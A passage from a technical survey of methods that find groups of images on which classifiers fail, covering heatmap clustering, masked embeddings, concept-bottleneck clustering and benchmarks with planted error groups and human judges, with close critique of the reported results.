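*ExMap* (Chakraborty, Sletten and Kampffmeyer, 2024) uses clusters of heatmaps in place of group labels. It computes an LRP heatmap of the predicted class for each validation image, then applies spectral clustering to the heatmaps, choosing the number of clusters from the gaps between the ten smallest eigenvalues. Each combination of a class label and a cluster becomes a *pseudo-group*, which any retraining method that needs group labels can use.

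The local version clusters each class separately. The global version clusters all the images together and then divides each cluster by class, so two clusters and two classes give four pseudo-groups, the same structure as in Waterbirds. Chakraborty and colleagues report results for the global version because it worked better. One possible reason is that a global cluster means the same thing in both classes. If a cluster contains images in which the network relied on water, including equal numbers of waterbirds and landbirds makes water useless for telling them apart within that cluster. Clustering each class separately might not produce groups that match across classes and can be balanced this way.

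For retraining, they mainly used *deep feature reweighting* (DFR), which keeps the network's features and retrains only the last layer on balanced groups. They compared three sources of groups: GEORGE's clusters of raw features, their own clusters of heatmaps, and the true labels of the validation images. The table gives worst-group accuracy. The spurious attribute is colour in the coloured digits, and either the background or a nearby object in UrbanCars, which shows city and country cars.

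| | Ordinary training | Feature clusters | Heatmap clusters | True labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 76.8% | 91.7% | 92.5% | 92.1% |
| CelebA | 41.1% | 83.3% | 84.4% | 86.9% |
| Coloured digits | 39.6% | 71.7% | 72.5% | 74.2% |
| UrbanCars, background | 55.6% | 69.1% | 71.4% | 77.5% |
| UrbanCars, object | 50.8% | 76.9% | 79.2% | 84.7% |

Clustering heatmaps gave better results each time, but only by 0.8 to 2.3 points. The retraining method made a much larger difference. On CelebA, GEORGE's worst-group accuracy was about 30 points lower with group DRO than with DFR. Readers who see only the last row of a results table might credit the heatmaps with a gain that came mostly from DFR.

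Besides using different vectors from ExMap, GEORGE also clusters within each class and uses a different algorithm. The algorithm probably doesn't explain the difference in results, since replacing spectral clustering with k-means changed ExMap's result on Waterbirds by only 0.1 points. But the advantage of global clustering over clustering within each class could explain some of it. Running GEORGE's features through the same global clustering would settle this.

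Two further tests showed larger differences. In one, Chakraborty and colleagues removed the backgrounds from the Waterbirds test images, and average accuracy fell by 53.9 points with ordinary training, 23.3 with feature clusters and 17.5 with heatmap clusters. It fell by 29.9 points with the true group labels, more than with either kind of cluster, so a smaller drop doesn't necessarily mean that a method found the groups more accurately.

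The other test used UrbanCars with both spurious attributes at once. The table shows how far accuracy falls below the average, in points, when one or both attributes are unusual for the type of car.

| Groups used for retraining | Unusual background | Unusual object | Both unusual |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 8.2 | 14.2 | 69.0 |
| Feature clusters | 7.0 | 15.4 | 63.4 |
| Heatmap clusters | 5.9 | 9.9 | 30.7 |
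| True labels, background only | 0.3 | 29.2 | 33.2 |
| True labels, both attributes | 4.6 | 5.4 | 14.2 |

Correcting only the background nearly removed the first drop but doubled the second, because the network then relied more on the object. Using heatmap clusters reduced all three drops and more than halved the one for cars with both an unusual background and an unusual object. Feature clusters barely reduced that drop. This is the best evidence in the paper for clustering heatmaps, although it comes from one artificial dataset. The dataset may also favour heatmaps, since the background and the object occupy different parts of the image and a heatmap can show which of the two the network used.

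Chakraborty and colleagues attribute the advantage to heatmaps leaving out features that don't affect the prediction. That fits the results on UrbanCars, but it is less clear what the clusters represent on Waterbirds. If a network relies on the background, its heatmap will highlight the area around the bird whether that area shows water or forest, so heatmaps for the two backgrounds may look much the same. The clusters might therefore separate images by whether the network relied on the background or the bird, rather than by the type of background. High accuracy after retraining is compatible with either explanation, and an auditor who wants to name the spurious feature would still have to look at the images.

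## Using attribution to choose what is embedded

Heatmaps don't record what they highlight, so clustering them may not separate a watery background from a forest. One remedy is to crop each image to the highlighted region and embed only the crop, so that the embedding describes what is in that region.

### Masking images before embedding them

Marani, Hanini and colleagues (2024), in *ViG-Bias*, add this step to Domino and FACTS, which both cluster CLIP embeddings. They compute a Grad-CAM heatmap for each image, scale it to run from 0 to 1, and define the masked image as

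$$h(x) = \mathbb{1}\left\{x \odot \text{GradCAM}(x) \ge \tau\right\}$$

Here $\odot$ multiplies each pixel by the heatmap's value at that position, and $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 where the condition holds and 0 elsewhere. CLIP then embeds $h(x)$ instead of $x$, and the rest of the procedure stays the same. For FACTS, the heatmaps come from the deliberately biased network.

The formula as written produces only zeros and ones. It would also drop dark pixels even where the heatmap is strongest, since a pixel with a brightness of 0.4 can't reach a threshold of 0.5. The processed images evidently contain more than zeros and ones, because an automatic captioner described one as a man in a suit and tie. The intended operation is probably $x \odot \mathbb{1}\{\text{GradCAM}(x) \ge \tau\}$, which keeps the pixels where the heatmap alone reaches the threshold and blanks out the rest.

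The captions also show what masking does. For one waterbird that the classifier took for a landbird, the caption of the original photograph mentions a biological species on rocks, while that of the masked version mentions only a forest in the mountains. Masking removed the bird and left the forest, which probably caused the error. Other captions mention a red tint or a distorted face, which probably come from the processing rather than the photograph. CLIP's embeddings may pick up the same artefacts.

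The threshold $\tau$ sets how much of the image is kept. A very low threshold keeps nearly everything, so the method is essentially ordinary Domino or FACTS, while a very high one leaves only a small patch for CLIP to embed, unlike the photographs it was trained on. Marani and colleagues recommend starting at 0.5 but tune the threshold for each dataset, and they describe performance as stable from 0.65 upwards. In their test on CelebA, masking helped at almost every threshold. This is reassuring because an auditor who doesn't know the true groups can't use precision to tune the threshold.

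### Overlap with faces and hair

Masking helps only if the heatmaps fall on the spurious feature. To check this, Marani and colleagues used the blond-hair task on CelebA, where the hair is the proper evidence and the face carries the spurious information about gender. A segmentation program outlined the hair and the face in each image. They then kept the part of the heatmap above 0.7, a threshold they chose by eye, and measured its overlap with each outline by *intersection over union*:

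$$\text{IoU}(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

Suppose the thresholded heatmap covers six cells of a grid. Four of them are on the face, which covers 12 cells, and two are on the hair, which covers 10. The overlap is $4/14 = 0.29$ with the face and $2/14 = 0.14$ with the hair.

In bias-conflicting images, the heatmaps overlapped significantly more with the face than with the hair. This fits a classifier that relies on gender, but the layout of the images could explain some of this difference. Grad-CAM heatmaps are coarse, faces are usually near the centre of a CelebA image, and hair surrounds the face, so a blurry heatmap of the hair would partly cover the face too. Repeating the measurement on a network trained without the correlation would show how much of the overlap comes from the bias.

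*Attention IoU* (2025) comes closer to this control. It introduces a related overlap score, uses Waterbirds to check that the score reflects a model's bias, and then changes the correlations in CelebA by training on subsets of the images. The scores suggested possible confounding features that CelebA's labels don't include.

### How much masking improved the groups

Marani and colleagues measured precision at 10 with and without masks.

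| Precision at 10 | Waterbirds | CelebA | NICO++, 75% correlation | NICO++, 90% | NICO++, 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domino | 90% | 87% | 24% | 24% | 24% |
| Domino with masks | 92% | 90% | 25% | 24% | 25.4% |
| FACTS | 100% | 100% | 55% | 60.8% | 61% |
| FACTS with masks | 100% | 100% | 60% | 66.7% | 65% |

Masking never lowered the score, but Domino's gains were only two and three points. Waterbirds has two bias-conflicting groups, so precision at 10 depends on 20 images, and one more correct image adds five points. CelebA has one such group, so one more correct image adds ten. Domino's gains therefore amount to less than half an image per run. They must be averages over several runs, but the paper doesn't report how much the runs varied. When Konforti and colleagues ran Domino five times on their own versions of the two datasets, the standard deviation was 9 points on Waterbirds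 and 12 on CelebA.

The unmasked scores also differ from those in Yenamandra and colleagues' earlier paper, and the differences are larger than any of these gains. Domino scores ten points lower on Waterbirds in the later paper, and FACTS scores ten points higher on CelebA. On NICO++ at 95% correlation, Domino scored higher without masks in the earlier paper than with masks in the later one.

The gains for FACTS on NICO++ are more believable. NICO++ has 30 bias-conflicting groups, so a gain of four to six points means 12 to 18 more correct images out of 300. The gain appears at all three correlation strengths, and the scores without masks are within a point of those in the original FACTS paper. However, part of the gain may come from tuning, because Marani and colleagues tuned the threshold and the unmasked methods had nothing equivalent to tune.

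Masks might have helped FACTS more than Domino because the two methods' heatmaps came from different networks. FACTS's biased network relies heavily on the context, so its heatmaps should mark grass or water more often than those of an ordinary network, which may mark the object. Nobody has tested this by giving Domino the biased network's heatmaps. Masking also changes only the CLIP embeddings. In the original test at 95% correlation, adding these embeddings to the logits raised the score by just four points, so a further four points would roughly double their contribution.

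### Captions of masked images

Marani and colleagues also added masks to Bias-to-Text, a method that looks for words instead of clusters. It captions the images, extracts keywords from the captions of misclassified ones, and ranks each keyword by how much more similar it is, in CLIP's embedding space, to the misclassified images than to the correctly classified ones. With masks, precision at 10 rose from 92% to 97% on Waterbirds and from 64% to 70% on CelebA.

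Without masks, the top keywords for blond people were "player", "artist" and "film", which don't suggest gender. With masks, the top keywords were words about men, including "beard", which are much more useful for naming the problem. But the tables list an accuracy of 31% for "player" and at least 80% for the words about men. The unmasked captions may have led to a narrower group on which the classifier fails more often, but with keywords that don't make clear what its members share. For landbirds, masking removed the top keyword, "ocean", though "beach" and "water" stayed near the top.

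They then used the keywords to assign training images to groups and retrained with group DRO. Worst-group accuracy on CelebA was 91.0% with masks, 87.8% without them and 88.4% with the true groups. Groups inferred from captions are unlikely to be better for training than the true ones, so a difference of about three points may be within the usual variation between training runs.

In another test, CLIP itself classified the images by comparing them with text descriptions that included the keywords. Masks raised worst-group accuracy from 55.0% to 63.1% on Waterbirds, but lowered it from 77.1% to 74.6% on NICO++ at 95% correlation. The paper's statement that masks improved worst-group accuracy on all datasets is therefore wrong for this version of NICO++.

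### Networks that predict concepts first

A mask selects part of an image, but the viewer must still work out what matters in it. CB-SLICE, the method by Konforti and colleagues, instead selects from a list of named concepts. It requires a *concept bottleneck model*, a network in two parts. The first part gives each concept a probability, for example 0.9 for "lake", and the second predicts the label from the concepts alone. In their experiments, Konforti and colleagues threshold the probabilities at 0.5, so the second part receives only a yes or no for each concept.

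CB-SLICE first looks for the concepts that matter most to the errors. For each misclassified image, it sets one concept at a time to absent and then to present, and measures how the predicted label changes. The score of concept $i$ is

$$T_i = (1-\hat c_i)\,D_{KL}(\hat y_{i=0}\,\|\,\hat y) + \hat c_i\,D_{KL}(\hat y_{i=1}\,\|\,\hat y)$$

where $\hat c_i$ is the concept's predicted probability and $\hat y$ is the original distribution over labels. The distributions $\hat y_{i=0}$ and $\hat y_{i=1}$ result from setting the concept to absent and present. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{KL}$ measures how much two distributions differ, and is zero if they are the same.

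Because the second part receives only yes or no, setting a concept to the value it already has changes nothing. One term is therefore always zero, and the score reduces to

$$T_i = \min(\hat c_i,\,1-\hat c_i)\;D_{KL}(\hat y_{\text{flipped}}\,\|\,\hat y)$$

Suppose the model gives a waterbird a 90% probability of being a landbird, and changing "lake" from absent to present would lower this to 30%. The divergence is

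$$0.3\ln\frac{0.3}{0.9} + 0.7\ln\frac{0.7}{0.1} \approx 1.03$$

If the model gives "lake" a probability of 0.4, the score is 0.41. If it gives 0.02, the score is only 0.02, although correcting the concept would fix the label just as well. The score is therefore higher for concepts that are influential and uncertain, and it can be low for a concept that the model gets wrong with great confidence.

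CB-SLICE averages the scores over the misclassified images of each true class and keeps the ten highest-scoring concepts per class. On Waterbirds, this leaves at most 20 of 116 concepts.

### Clustering the errors by concept

CB-SLICE then fits a Gaussian mixture to the misclassified validation images, using the selected concepts' logits, $\log\frac{\hat c_i}{1-\hat c_i}$, as coordinates. Two extra terms in the training objective reward clusters whose membership predicts both the images' true concepts and the concepts the model predicted. These terms encourage clusters of images that share a specific mistake, such as a lake that the model missed. To name a cluster, CB-SLICE changes each concept again and finds the ones that most affect which cluster an image belongs to.

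Konforti and colleagues tested the selection step on Waterbirds. Keeping the ten concepts per class worked substantially better than using all 116, both in matching the true groups and in the coherence of the clusters. As with weighted features, the likely reason is that most of the 112 bird attributes have little to do with a given error but would still contribute to the distances between images.

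Comparing true and predicted concepts can also show which part of the network failed. In a task where the network adds two handwritten digits between 0 and 3, one cluster consisted of pairs with a 3 on the right that the first part had classified as a 2. Another consisted of pairs of ones that the first part had classified correctly but the second part had added incorrectly. Most pairs of ones in the training data were red and these were not, so the second part had been trained on few examples like them. The first problem calls for more varied images of threes and the second for more pairs of ones that aren't red.

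On Waterbirds, one cluster contained landbirds that the model misclassified as waterbirds after wrongly predicting "medium size". About 94% of the birds with this attribute are waterbirds. The model classified about 80% of landbirds on water correctly, so the background alone doesn't explain the errors, and size may be part of the cause. Konforti and colleagues support this with counts from the dataset. They could have tested it directly by correcting the predicted size for these images and counting how many classifications became correct.

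### Ranking the groups

Some clusters will contain unrelated errors, so CB-SLICE ranks them by two properties. The first is misprediction coherence, the agreement in the wrong label that Section 1 introduced. Images can belong partly to several clusters, so the calculation weights each image by its probability of belonging to cluster $j$:

$$MC_j = 1 + \frac{1}{\log L}\sum_{l=1}^{L} p_j^{(l)}\log p_j^{(l)}, \qquad p_j^{(l)} = \frac{1}{N_j}\sum_{x:\,\hat y(x)=l} P(j \mid x)$$

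Here $L$ is the number of labels, $\hat y(x)$ is the predicted label, and $N_j$ is the cluster's size, measured as the sum of the membership probabilities.

The second property is compactness, $SC_j$, the average cosine similarity between the images' concept logits and the centre of their cluster. The final score combines the two and penalises small clusters:

$$SI_j = \left(1-e^{-N_j/\tau}\right)\cdot\frac12\left(MC_j + \frac{1+SC_j}{2}\right)$$

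In this formula, $\tau$ controls the size penalty and is unrelated to the mask threshold. With $\tau = 20$, a cluster of 40 images with the same wrong label and a compactness of 0.8 scores 0.82. A cluster of five such images with the same compactness scores 0.21. If a task has two labels and the 40 errors are split evenly between them, the coherence is zero and the larger cluster's score falls to 0.39.

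With only two labels, coherence can't separate waterbirds in front of trees from blurry ones, so compactness has to do that.

### Comparison with other methods

Konforti and colleagues tested CB-SLICE on four datasets with two known error groups each. On CelebA, the task was to predict the person's sex instead of hair colour, and the error groups were blond men and women with heavy makeup. MetaShift contains photographs of cats and dogs, and its error groups are cats outdoors and dogs indoors. The fourth dataset was the digit sums.

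In the table, the first number is precision at 10 and the second is the share of the whole matched cluster that belongs to the true group. Both are averages over five runs on concept models whose parts were trained one after the other. HiBug2 tries combinations of up to three concepts and keeps those with below-average accuracy.

| | Waterbirds | CelebA | MetaShift | Digit sums |
|---|---|---|---|---|
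| K-means | 0.11 / 0.03 | 0.17 / 0.13 | 0.21 / 0.16 | 0.05 / 0.08 |
| Spotlight | 0.05 / 0.04 | 0.00 / 0.09 | 0.20 / 0.10 | 0.05 / 0.01 |
| GEORGE | 0.22 / 0.13 | 0.49 / 0.17 | 0.83 / 0.69 | 0.17 / 0.09 |
| HiBug2 | 0.20 / 0.25 | 0.55 / 0.51 | 0.60 / 0.49 | 0.50 / 0.56 |
| Domino | 0.72 / 0.17 | 0.63 / 0.45 | 0.70 / 0.51 | 0.44 / 0.20 |
| CB-SLICE | 0.78 / 0.70 | 0.92 / 0.66 | 0.82 / 0.76 | 0.95 / 0.90 |

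CB-SLICE had the highest precision on three datasets and matched GEORGE on MetaShift. Its 6-point lead over Domino on Waterbirds is uncertain because the standard deviations are 7 and 3 points. The lead grew to 21 points when both parts of the concept model were trained together. The difference was much larger on the second measure. Domino's ten most typical images were mostly right, but the rest of its clusters contained mostly other birds.

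Much of CB-SLICE's advantage probably comes from clustering only the errors. Konforti and colleagues changed the Waterbirds validation set to have the same proportions as the training set, so the two error groups make up only 5% of its 3,696 images. Their accuracy figures imply that the same groups make up about 44% of the errors. The other methods searched for these images among all 3,696, while CB-SLICE started from the roughly 115 errors. K-means got a share of 0.03, which is about what random clusters would give.

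Sorting the errors by true class, without any clustering, is a simple control that shows how much this matters. By the same figures, about 91% of the misclassified landbirds were on water and about 27% of the misclassified waterbirds were on land, so the control would get an average share of about 0.59. That is far better than the other methods on Waterbirds and not very far below CB-SLICE's 0.70. With joint training, the control would score about 0.53, compared with CB-SLICE's 0.76. The concepts add something, but running k-means and Domino on the errors alone would give a fairer estimate of how much.

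The number of clusters also put the other methods at a disadvantage. For all of them except HiBug2, Konforti and colleagues chose the number by silhouette score, which gave between two and six clusters on Waterbirds. A group of 44 waterbirds on land is unlikely to get its own cluster when four clusters cover 3,696 images. CB-SLICE used ten clusters for the errors alone. This may help explain why Domino's precision on an ordinary Waterbirds network was only 53% here, compared with 100% and 90% in the two earlier papers. The task is also much easier on the standard test set, where half of the birds in each class are on the unusual background.

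### The cost of concept labels

CB-SLICE needs a concept model, and training one normally requires a label for every concept in every training image. More importantly, someone has to think of the concepts first. In these tests, the list always included the spurious attribute. Konforti and colleagues added four background types to the Waterbirds concepts and a "red" concept to the digit sums, and CelebA's annotations include blond hair and heavy makeup. For MetaShift, CLIP labelled most of the concepts automatically, but the researchers supplied "indoor" and "outdoor".

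With those labels, an auditor could find the known groups by comparing error rates for each combination of class and concept. HiBug2 does roughly this and used the same true concept labels, but it performed much worse than CB-SLICE. CB-SLICE is therefore better at sorting errors among known concepts, which is useful when there are 116 of them. The tests don't show that it can find a spurious attribute that nobody has listed, which is usually the reason to cluster embeddings.

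A concept model may also fail on different images than the network in use does. The table gives validation accuracy on some of the error groups.

| | Ordinary network | Concept model, parts trained in turn | Concept model, parts trained together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds on land | 75.0% | 47.7% | 63.6% |
| Blond men | 95.6% | 76.9% | 69.8% |
| Cats outdoors | 68.0% | 56.0% | 38.0% |
| Dogs indoors | 76.0% | 48.0% | 42.0% |

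The ordinary network classified nearly all blond men correctly, so they would barely count as an error group in an audit of that network. As with FACTS, the auditor still has to measure the original network's accuracy on each group.

Section 5's warning against using predictions to assign new images to clusters also applies to predicted concepts. These concepts determine the concept model's label, so almost all new waterbirds that match an error cluster's concepts will be errors by construction. The assignment has to use an embedding from outside the concept model.

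### What each method can miss

Marani and colleagues point out that masking can't isolate a cue that has no specific location. If X-rays from one scanner are slightly noisier, for example, the noise is everywhere in the image. Masking also can't separate cues that are in the same place as the object. A mask over a face keeps gender, age, expression and lighting together, so CLIP may still group the faces by the wrong one.

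CB-SLICE could find the scanner problem if the concept list included the scanner and the network could recognise it from the image. Hospitals often record which machine took an X-ray, so this label might already exist. A label for chest drains is less likely to exist. A heatmap can mark the drain without one, but CB-SLICE can then describe the errors only in terms of other concepts. If patients without drains also tended to be younger and age was on the list, it might describe the group by age.

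CB-SLICE cannot find shortcuts that cause few or no errors in the validation images, because it starts by discarding every correctly classified image. Masked Domino keeps those images but still ranks its groups by how far the predictions differ from the true labels. Masked FACTS has the best chance of finding such a shortcut, because its biased network may fail on rare images that the original network has learned to classify. However, the validation set must contain at least a few of these rare images.

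## Tests against planted groups and with human judges

Waterbirds and CelebA each have only one or two well-known error groups. Nobody has a full list of error groups for an ordinary dataset, so a cluster that matches no known group may be a mistake or a discovery, like the barred sevens in Section 3. Researchers get around this by planting groups. They alter the training data so that a network fails on images with a chosen trait, then check whether a method can find those images without being given the trait.

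### Planting groups in real data

Eyuboglu and colleagues built 1,235 tests of this kind for Domino in 2022, and later papers call the collection dcbench. Each test has a dataset, a model and labels that mark the planted group. The data are images from CelebA, ImageNet and a large collection of chest X-rays, along with EEG recordings of brain activity. The planted groups follow the three causes of error in Section 1:

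- Rare groups make up 1% to 10% of their class.
- Correlation groups break a link between the label and another attribute, with a correlation between 0.2 and 0.8.
- Mislabelled groups have the wrong label on 1% to 30% of their images.

The test includes a trained network only if its accuracy is at least ten points lower on the planted group. The network may also have error groups that nobody planted, and a method that finds one of those gets no credit. Eyuboglu and colleagues therefore added simulated models, which make more errors inside the planted group and scatter the rest at random. Simulated models have no features, so they are useful only for testing methods that use an outside embedding.

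Domino found 36% of the planted groups, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. A group counted as found if one of the method's clusters identified it with precision above a set threshold.

The tests also compared embeddings with Domino's clustering algorithm held fixed. For trained networks and natural images, CLIP and BiT did equally well, and both beat the classifier's own features by nearly 15 points in precision at 10. CLIP's lead over the classifier's features was much smaller for correlation groups, probably because a network that relies on an attribute tends to encode it.

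Wang and colleagues later ran InfEmbed on the same benchmark with trained models. Each cell gives precision at 10 for Domino, followed by InfEmbed.

| | Rare | Correlation | Mislabelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural images | 0.40 / 0.65 | 0.45 / 0.55 | 0.60 / 0.67 |
| Medical images | 0.39 / 0.57 | 0.60 / 0.62 | 0.58 / 0.73 |
| EEG recordings | 0.60 / 0.64 | 0.55 / 0.65 | 0.90 / 0.81 |

InfEmbed's lead over Domino is largest for rare groups in images and almost disappears for spurious correlations in X-rays. MCSD, the neighbour-graph method by Yu and colleagues, also beat Domino on groups of these three kinds. Comparing the two leads wouldn't show which method is better, because Domino scored 0.53 for rare groups in that paper, well above either of its image scores here.

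### What precision at 10 leaves out

Suppose a planted group makes up 200 of 4,000 images, and a method returns ten clusters. In one of them, the ten highest-ranked images all belong to the group, so precision at 10 is 1. The score would be the same even if the rest of that cluster were unrelated images, the other 190 members of the group were scattered elsewhere, and the other nine clusters were noise.

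Scoring only the best-matching cluster also raises low scores. If the ten clusters were random, each would have a precision at 10 of 0.05 on average, the group's share of the data, but the best of the ten would average about 0.17. The best of 25 random clusters would average about 0.22. Small differences between low scores therefore mean little unless the methods return similar numbers of clusters.

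A perfect score can lead to a false conclusion. Plumb and colleagues point to examples in the Domino paper where the planted group was people wearing glasses and Domino returned men wearing glasses. Every image belonged to the planted group, but someone looking at them might conclude that the classifier has a gender bias. To catch this, a test must also measure how much of the planted group the method recovered.

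### SpotCheck

Plumb and colleagues designed SpotCheck in 2022 to measure both missed groups and false ones. It generates simple drawings of squares, rectangles, circles and text, which vary in size, colour and texture. A ResNet-18 predicts whether a drawing contains a square. An error group might be all drawings with an orange striped square, some text and a speckled background.

The planted-group tests used 100 set-ups, each with one to three error groups defined by five to seven features. Each group was planted by giving all its training images the wrong label. The trained networks were almost always wrong inside the groups and about 99% accurate outside them, which rules out other groups with low accuracy.

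Gentler ways of planting groups were unreliable. In 50 trials, leaving the group out of training never produced the intended error groups. Flipping each label in the group with 50% probability produced them in 36 trials, and flipping with 30% probability did so in only five. SpotCheck's groups are therefore much more extreme than most real ones.

A reported cluster *belongs* to a true group if at least 80% of its images come from that group. A method *finds* a true group if the clusters that belong to it together contain at least 80% of its images:

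$$\frac{\left|\left(\bigcup_{k\,\in\,K_m}\hat\Psi_k\right)\cap\Psi_m\right|}{|\Psi_m|} \ge 0.8$$

Here $\Psi_m$ is the true group, $\hat\Psi_k$ is a reported cluster and $K_m$ is the set of clusters that belong to $\Psi_m$. Combining clusters is fair because a person who sees "zebras with people" and "zebras without people" can work out that the problem is zebras. The *discovery rate* is the share of true groups that the method finds, and the *false discovery rate* is the share of reported clusters that belong to no true group.

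For example, suppose a network has two error groups, A and B, with 100 images each, and a method reports four clusters.

| Cluster | Images | From A | From B | Belongs to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 45 | 0 | A |
| 2 | 50 | 42 | 0 | A |
| 3 | 60 | 0 | 60 | B |
| 4 | 40 | 0 | 10 | neither |

Clusters 1 and 2 together contain 87% of A, so the method finds A. Cluster 3 is pure but contains only 60% of B, so the method misses B. The discovery rate is 50% and the false discovery rate is 25%, although precision at 10 could be perfect for both groups.

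Plumb and colleagues compared PlaneSpot, Spotlight and Domino with Barlow, which applies a decision tree to the features of a network trained to resist adversarial perturbations. Each method could return up to ten clusters.

| | Discovery rate | False discovery rate |
|---|---|---|
| PlaneSpot | 0.88 | 0.02 |
| Spotlight | 0.79 | 0.09 |
| Domino | 0.64 | 0.07 |
| Barlow | 0.43 | 0.03 |

The false discovery rates make the methods look better than they are, because they leave out set-ups in which a method found no group and count only the top-ranked clusters needed to reach the discovery rate. Someone who read all ten clusters might see many more false groups than these rates suggest.

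The design also favours methods that cluster the classifier's own features, as PlaneSpot and Spotlight do. The accuracy gap is nearly 99 points, far larger than most real gaps, so by the argument in Section 1 an error group hardly overlaps with the correctly classified images in that feature space. When Plumb and colleagues gave Domino the classifier's features instead of CLIP embeddings, its discovery rate rose from 0.64 to 0.80 and its false discovery rate fell to 0.02. They suggest that CLIP suits photographs better than synthetic drawings, which would also help explain why dcbench favoured CLIP.

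### Several groups in one cluster

To see why methods missed groups, Plumb and colleagues tracked what happened to the images in each missed group.

| Share of the images in missed groups | PlaneSpot | Spotlight | Domino | Barlow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In a cluster that belongs to the group | 0% | 46% | 38% | 15% |
| In a cluster that merges several error groups | 57% | 33% | 36% | 39% |
| In a cluster with too many images from outside the error groups | 42% | 4% | 24% | 44% |
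| In no cluster | 0% | 13% | 0% | 2% |

Merging error groups was a major cause of failure for all four methods. The argument in Section 1 explains how error groups can be separated from images that the classifier gets right, but not from each other. In SpotCheck, the classifier misses the square in every planted group, so losses, labels and confidence are nearly the same across groups. The groups can be told apart only by how their images look.

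Plumb and colleagues looked at PlaneSpot's two-dimensional maps for the ten set-ups with the most merging, and in eight of them the groups were easy to separate by eye. They conclude that the clustering algorithm caused the merging. An auditor should therefore look for more than one pattern in a weak cluster, and splitting the cluster again may help.

When a model had more planted groups, all four methods found a smaller share of them and had higher false discovery rates. Many earlier tests, including most of dcbench's comparisons, planted one group per model and may make discovery look easier than it is. All methods except Spotlight also did worse when more features defined the group. This is partly because each extra feature roughly halves the number of matching images, which makes the groups smaller.

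Every method was also less likely to find groups defined by whether the square was above or below the middle of the image than groups defined by other features. PlaneSpot and Spotlight were less sensitive to the choice of features than Domino and Barlow, which used outside networks.

### Settings that nobody can tune in practice

Plumb and colleagues tuned each method on 20 further set-ups where they knew the true groups. The best settings made a large difference.

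| Method | Setting | Discovery rate at different values |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlight | minimum size, as a share of the data | 0.49 at 0.5%, 0.88 at 1% and 2%, 0.48 at 4% |
| Domino | weight on labels and predictions | 0.48 at 5, 0.72 at 10, 0.70 at 15, 0.60 at 20 |
| PlaneSpot | weight on confidence | 0.57 at 0, 0.95 at 0.025, 0.88 at 0.05, 0.87 at 0.1 |

An auditor who doesn't know the groups can't make this comparison. Spotlight is the most worrying case, because setting its minimum size to half or twice a good value could make it miss nearly half of the groups it would otherwise find. Even its two best values differed in how well they found broad and narrow groups. Running Spotlight at several sizes is safer than looking for one correct value.

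PlaneSpot improved greatly with a confidence weight of only 0.025, which makes the whole range of confidence one-fortieth as wide as the map. A Gaussian cluster can be very thin in one direction, so a small gap between right and wrong predictions may be enough to separate them. This again depends on SpotCheck's extreme errors, because a network with less clear-cut failures would produce more confidence values in between.

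PlaneSpot's discovery rate also depended on the number of dimensions. On 50 held-out set-ups, it was about 0.85 with two or four dimensions, but 0.66 with eight and 0.53 with sixteen. With two dimensions, t-SNE, another method that preserves neighbourhoods, did as well as scvis, while principal component analysis reached only 0.70.

### The same tests on photographs

To check whether these results hold for real images, Plumb and colleagues planted groups in COCO by mislabelling photographs. The networks had to detect animals, vehicles or furniture, and an error group might be "zebras" or "elephants with people". The analysis covered only the 65 of 90 set-ups where the intended groups appeared. A smaller experiment used bird photographs from OpenImages, with species such as chickens as the error groups.

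| Discovery rate | COCO | OpenImages |
|---|---|---|
| PlaneSpot | 0.48 | 0.61 |
| Domino | 0.38 | 0.57 |
| Spotlight | 0.14 | 0.56 |
| Barlow | 0.09 | 0.39 |

Discovery rates were far lower on COCO than on SpotCheck, even though clusters needed only 50% precision and 50% combined recall. The OpenImages test lowered the required recall to 30%. The best three methods on OpenImages were within about one standard error of each other, so their order is uncertain.

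More groups and narrower groups again made discovery harder on COCO. Domino did better than PlaneSpot when there was one broad group but worse when there were several. Nobody can calculate a false discovery rate on these photographs, because the networks may have real error groups besides the planted ones.

Plumb and colleagues also inspected two-dimensional maps of image embeddings from networks trained on unaltered data. Many error groups from earlier papers were visible, including blond men in CelebA, whom GEORGE had failed to isolate without an outside network's embeddings. But some groups formed tiny clusters or strange shapes, and photographs of frisbees without dogs or people looked more like outliers than a cluster. A standard clustering algorithm would probably miss these, but a person could select them by hand.

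### InfEmbed on SpotCheck

Wang and colleagues repeated SpotCheck with a subset of its features. PlaneSpot's discovery rate was 0.85 and its false discovery rate 0.07, close to the original results. InfEmbed found more groups, with a discovery rate of 0.91, but its false discovery rate was 0.15. An auditor would have to weigh the extra groups against more time spent checking false ones.

The six-point lead is uncertain, because the table gives a margin of 0.09 for InfEmbed's discovery rate. The margin it gives for the false discovery rate is 0.62, which is too large to be the standard error of an average of shares between 0 and 1. The averages for Spotlight, Domino and Barlow are the same as in the original paper, so Wang and colleagues may have copied them instead of running those methods on the new set-ups.

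They then replaced k-means in InfEmbed with two other algorithms. The discovery rate was 0.92 with DBSCAN, the older algorithm that HDBSCAN extends, and 0.89 with spectral clustering, so the choice of algorithm had little effect on how many groups InfEmbed found. They don't give false discovery rates for these versions, so one algorithm might return many more false groups than another.

### What people conclude from clusters

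In all these tests, a computer compares images with a list of known groups, but in an audit a person has to look at a cluster and state what is wrong. *Where Does My Model Underperform?* reports a 2023 experiment on how often people get this right. The four researchers who ran it had designed PlaneSpot.

Researchers trained a ResNet-18 to recognise objects in COCO photographs without planting any errors. For each of five objects (aeroplanes, trains, giraffes, skis and broccoli), they obtained four clusters from Domino and four from PlaneSpot. As a baseline, they also drew four random sets of misclassified images per object, making 60 sets in total.

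The 15 participants were computer science students with some background in machine learning. Each saw 12 sets, four from each source, without knowing which source a set came from. Before seeing the sets for an object, participants saw 40 random photographs of it and the network's average accuracy. For each set, they then looked at its top 20 images, with the errors marked in red, and did three things:

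1. They described in words a group on which the network does badly.
2. They marked the images that matched their description.
3. They rated how hard the set was to describe.

Three people described each set, which produced 180 descriptions. To test a description, the researchers used CLIP to rank photographs of the object by how well they matched it, then checked the photographs by hand and kept up to 40 that did. They counted the description as correct if the network's accuracy on these photographs was at least 20 points lower than on typical photographs of the same object. They excluded 44 descriptions for which they found fewer than 15 matching photographs, leaving 136 to test.

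| | Random errors | PlaneSpot | Domino |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct descriptions | 35% | 49% | 73% |
| Images matching the description, out of 20 | 8.8 | 12.8 | 12.9 |

Participants found both methods' clusters easier to describe than random errors, and their descriptions covered more of the images. But only Domino's advantage in correct descriptions was statistically significant. The ranking stayed the same when the researchers changed the 20-point threshold.

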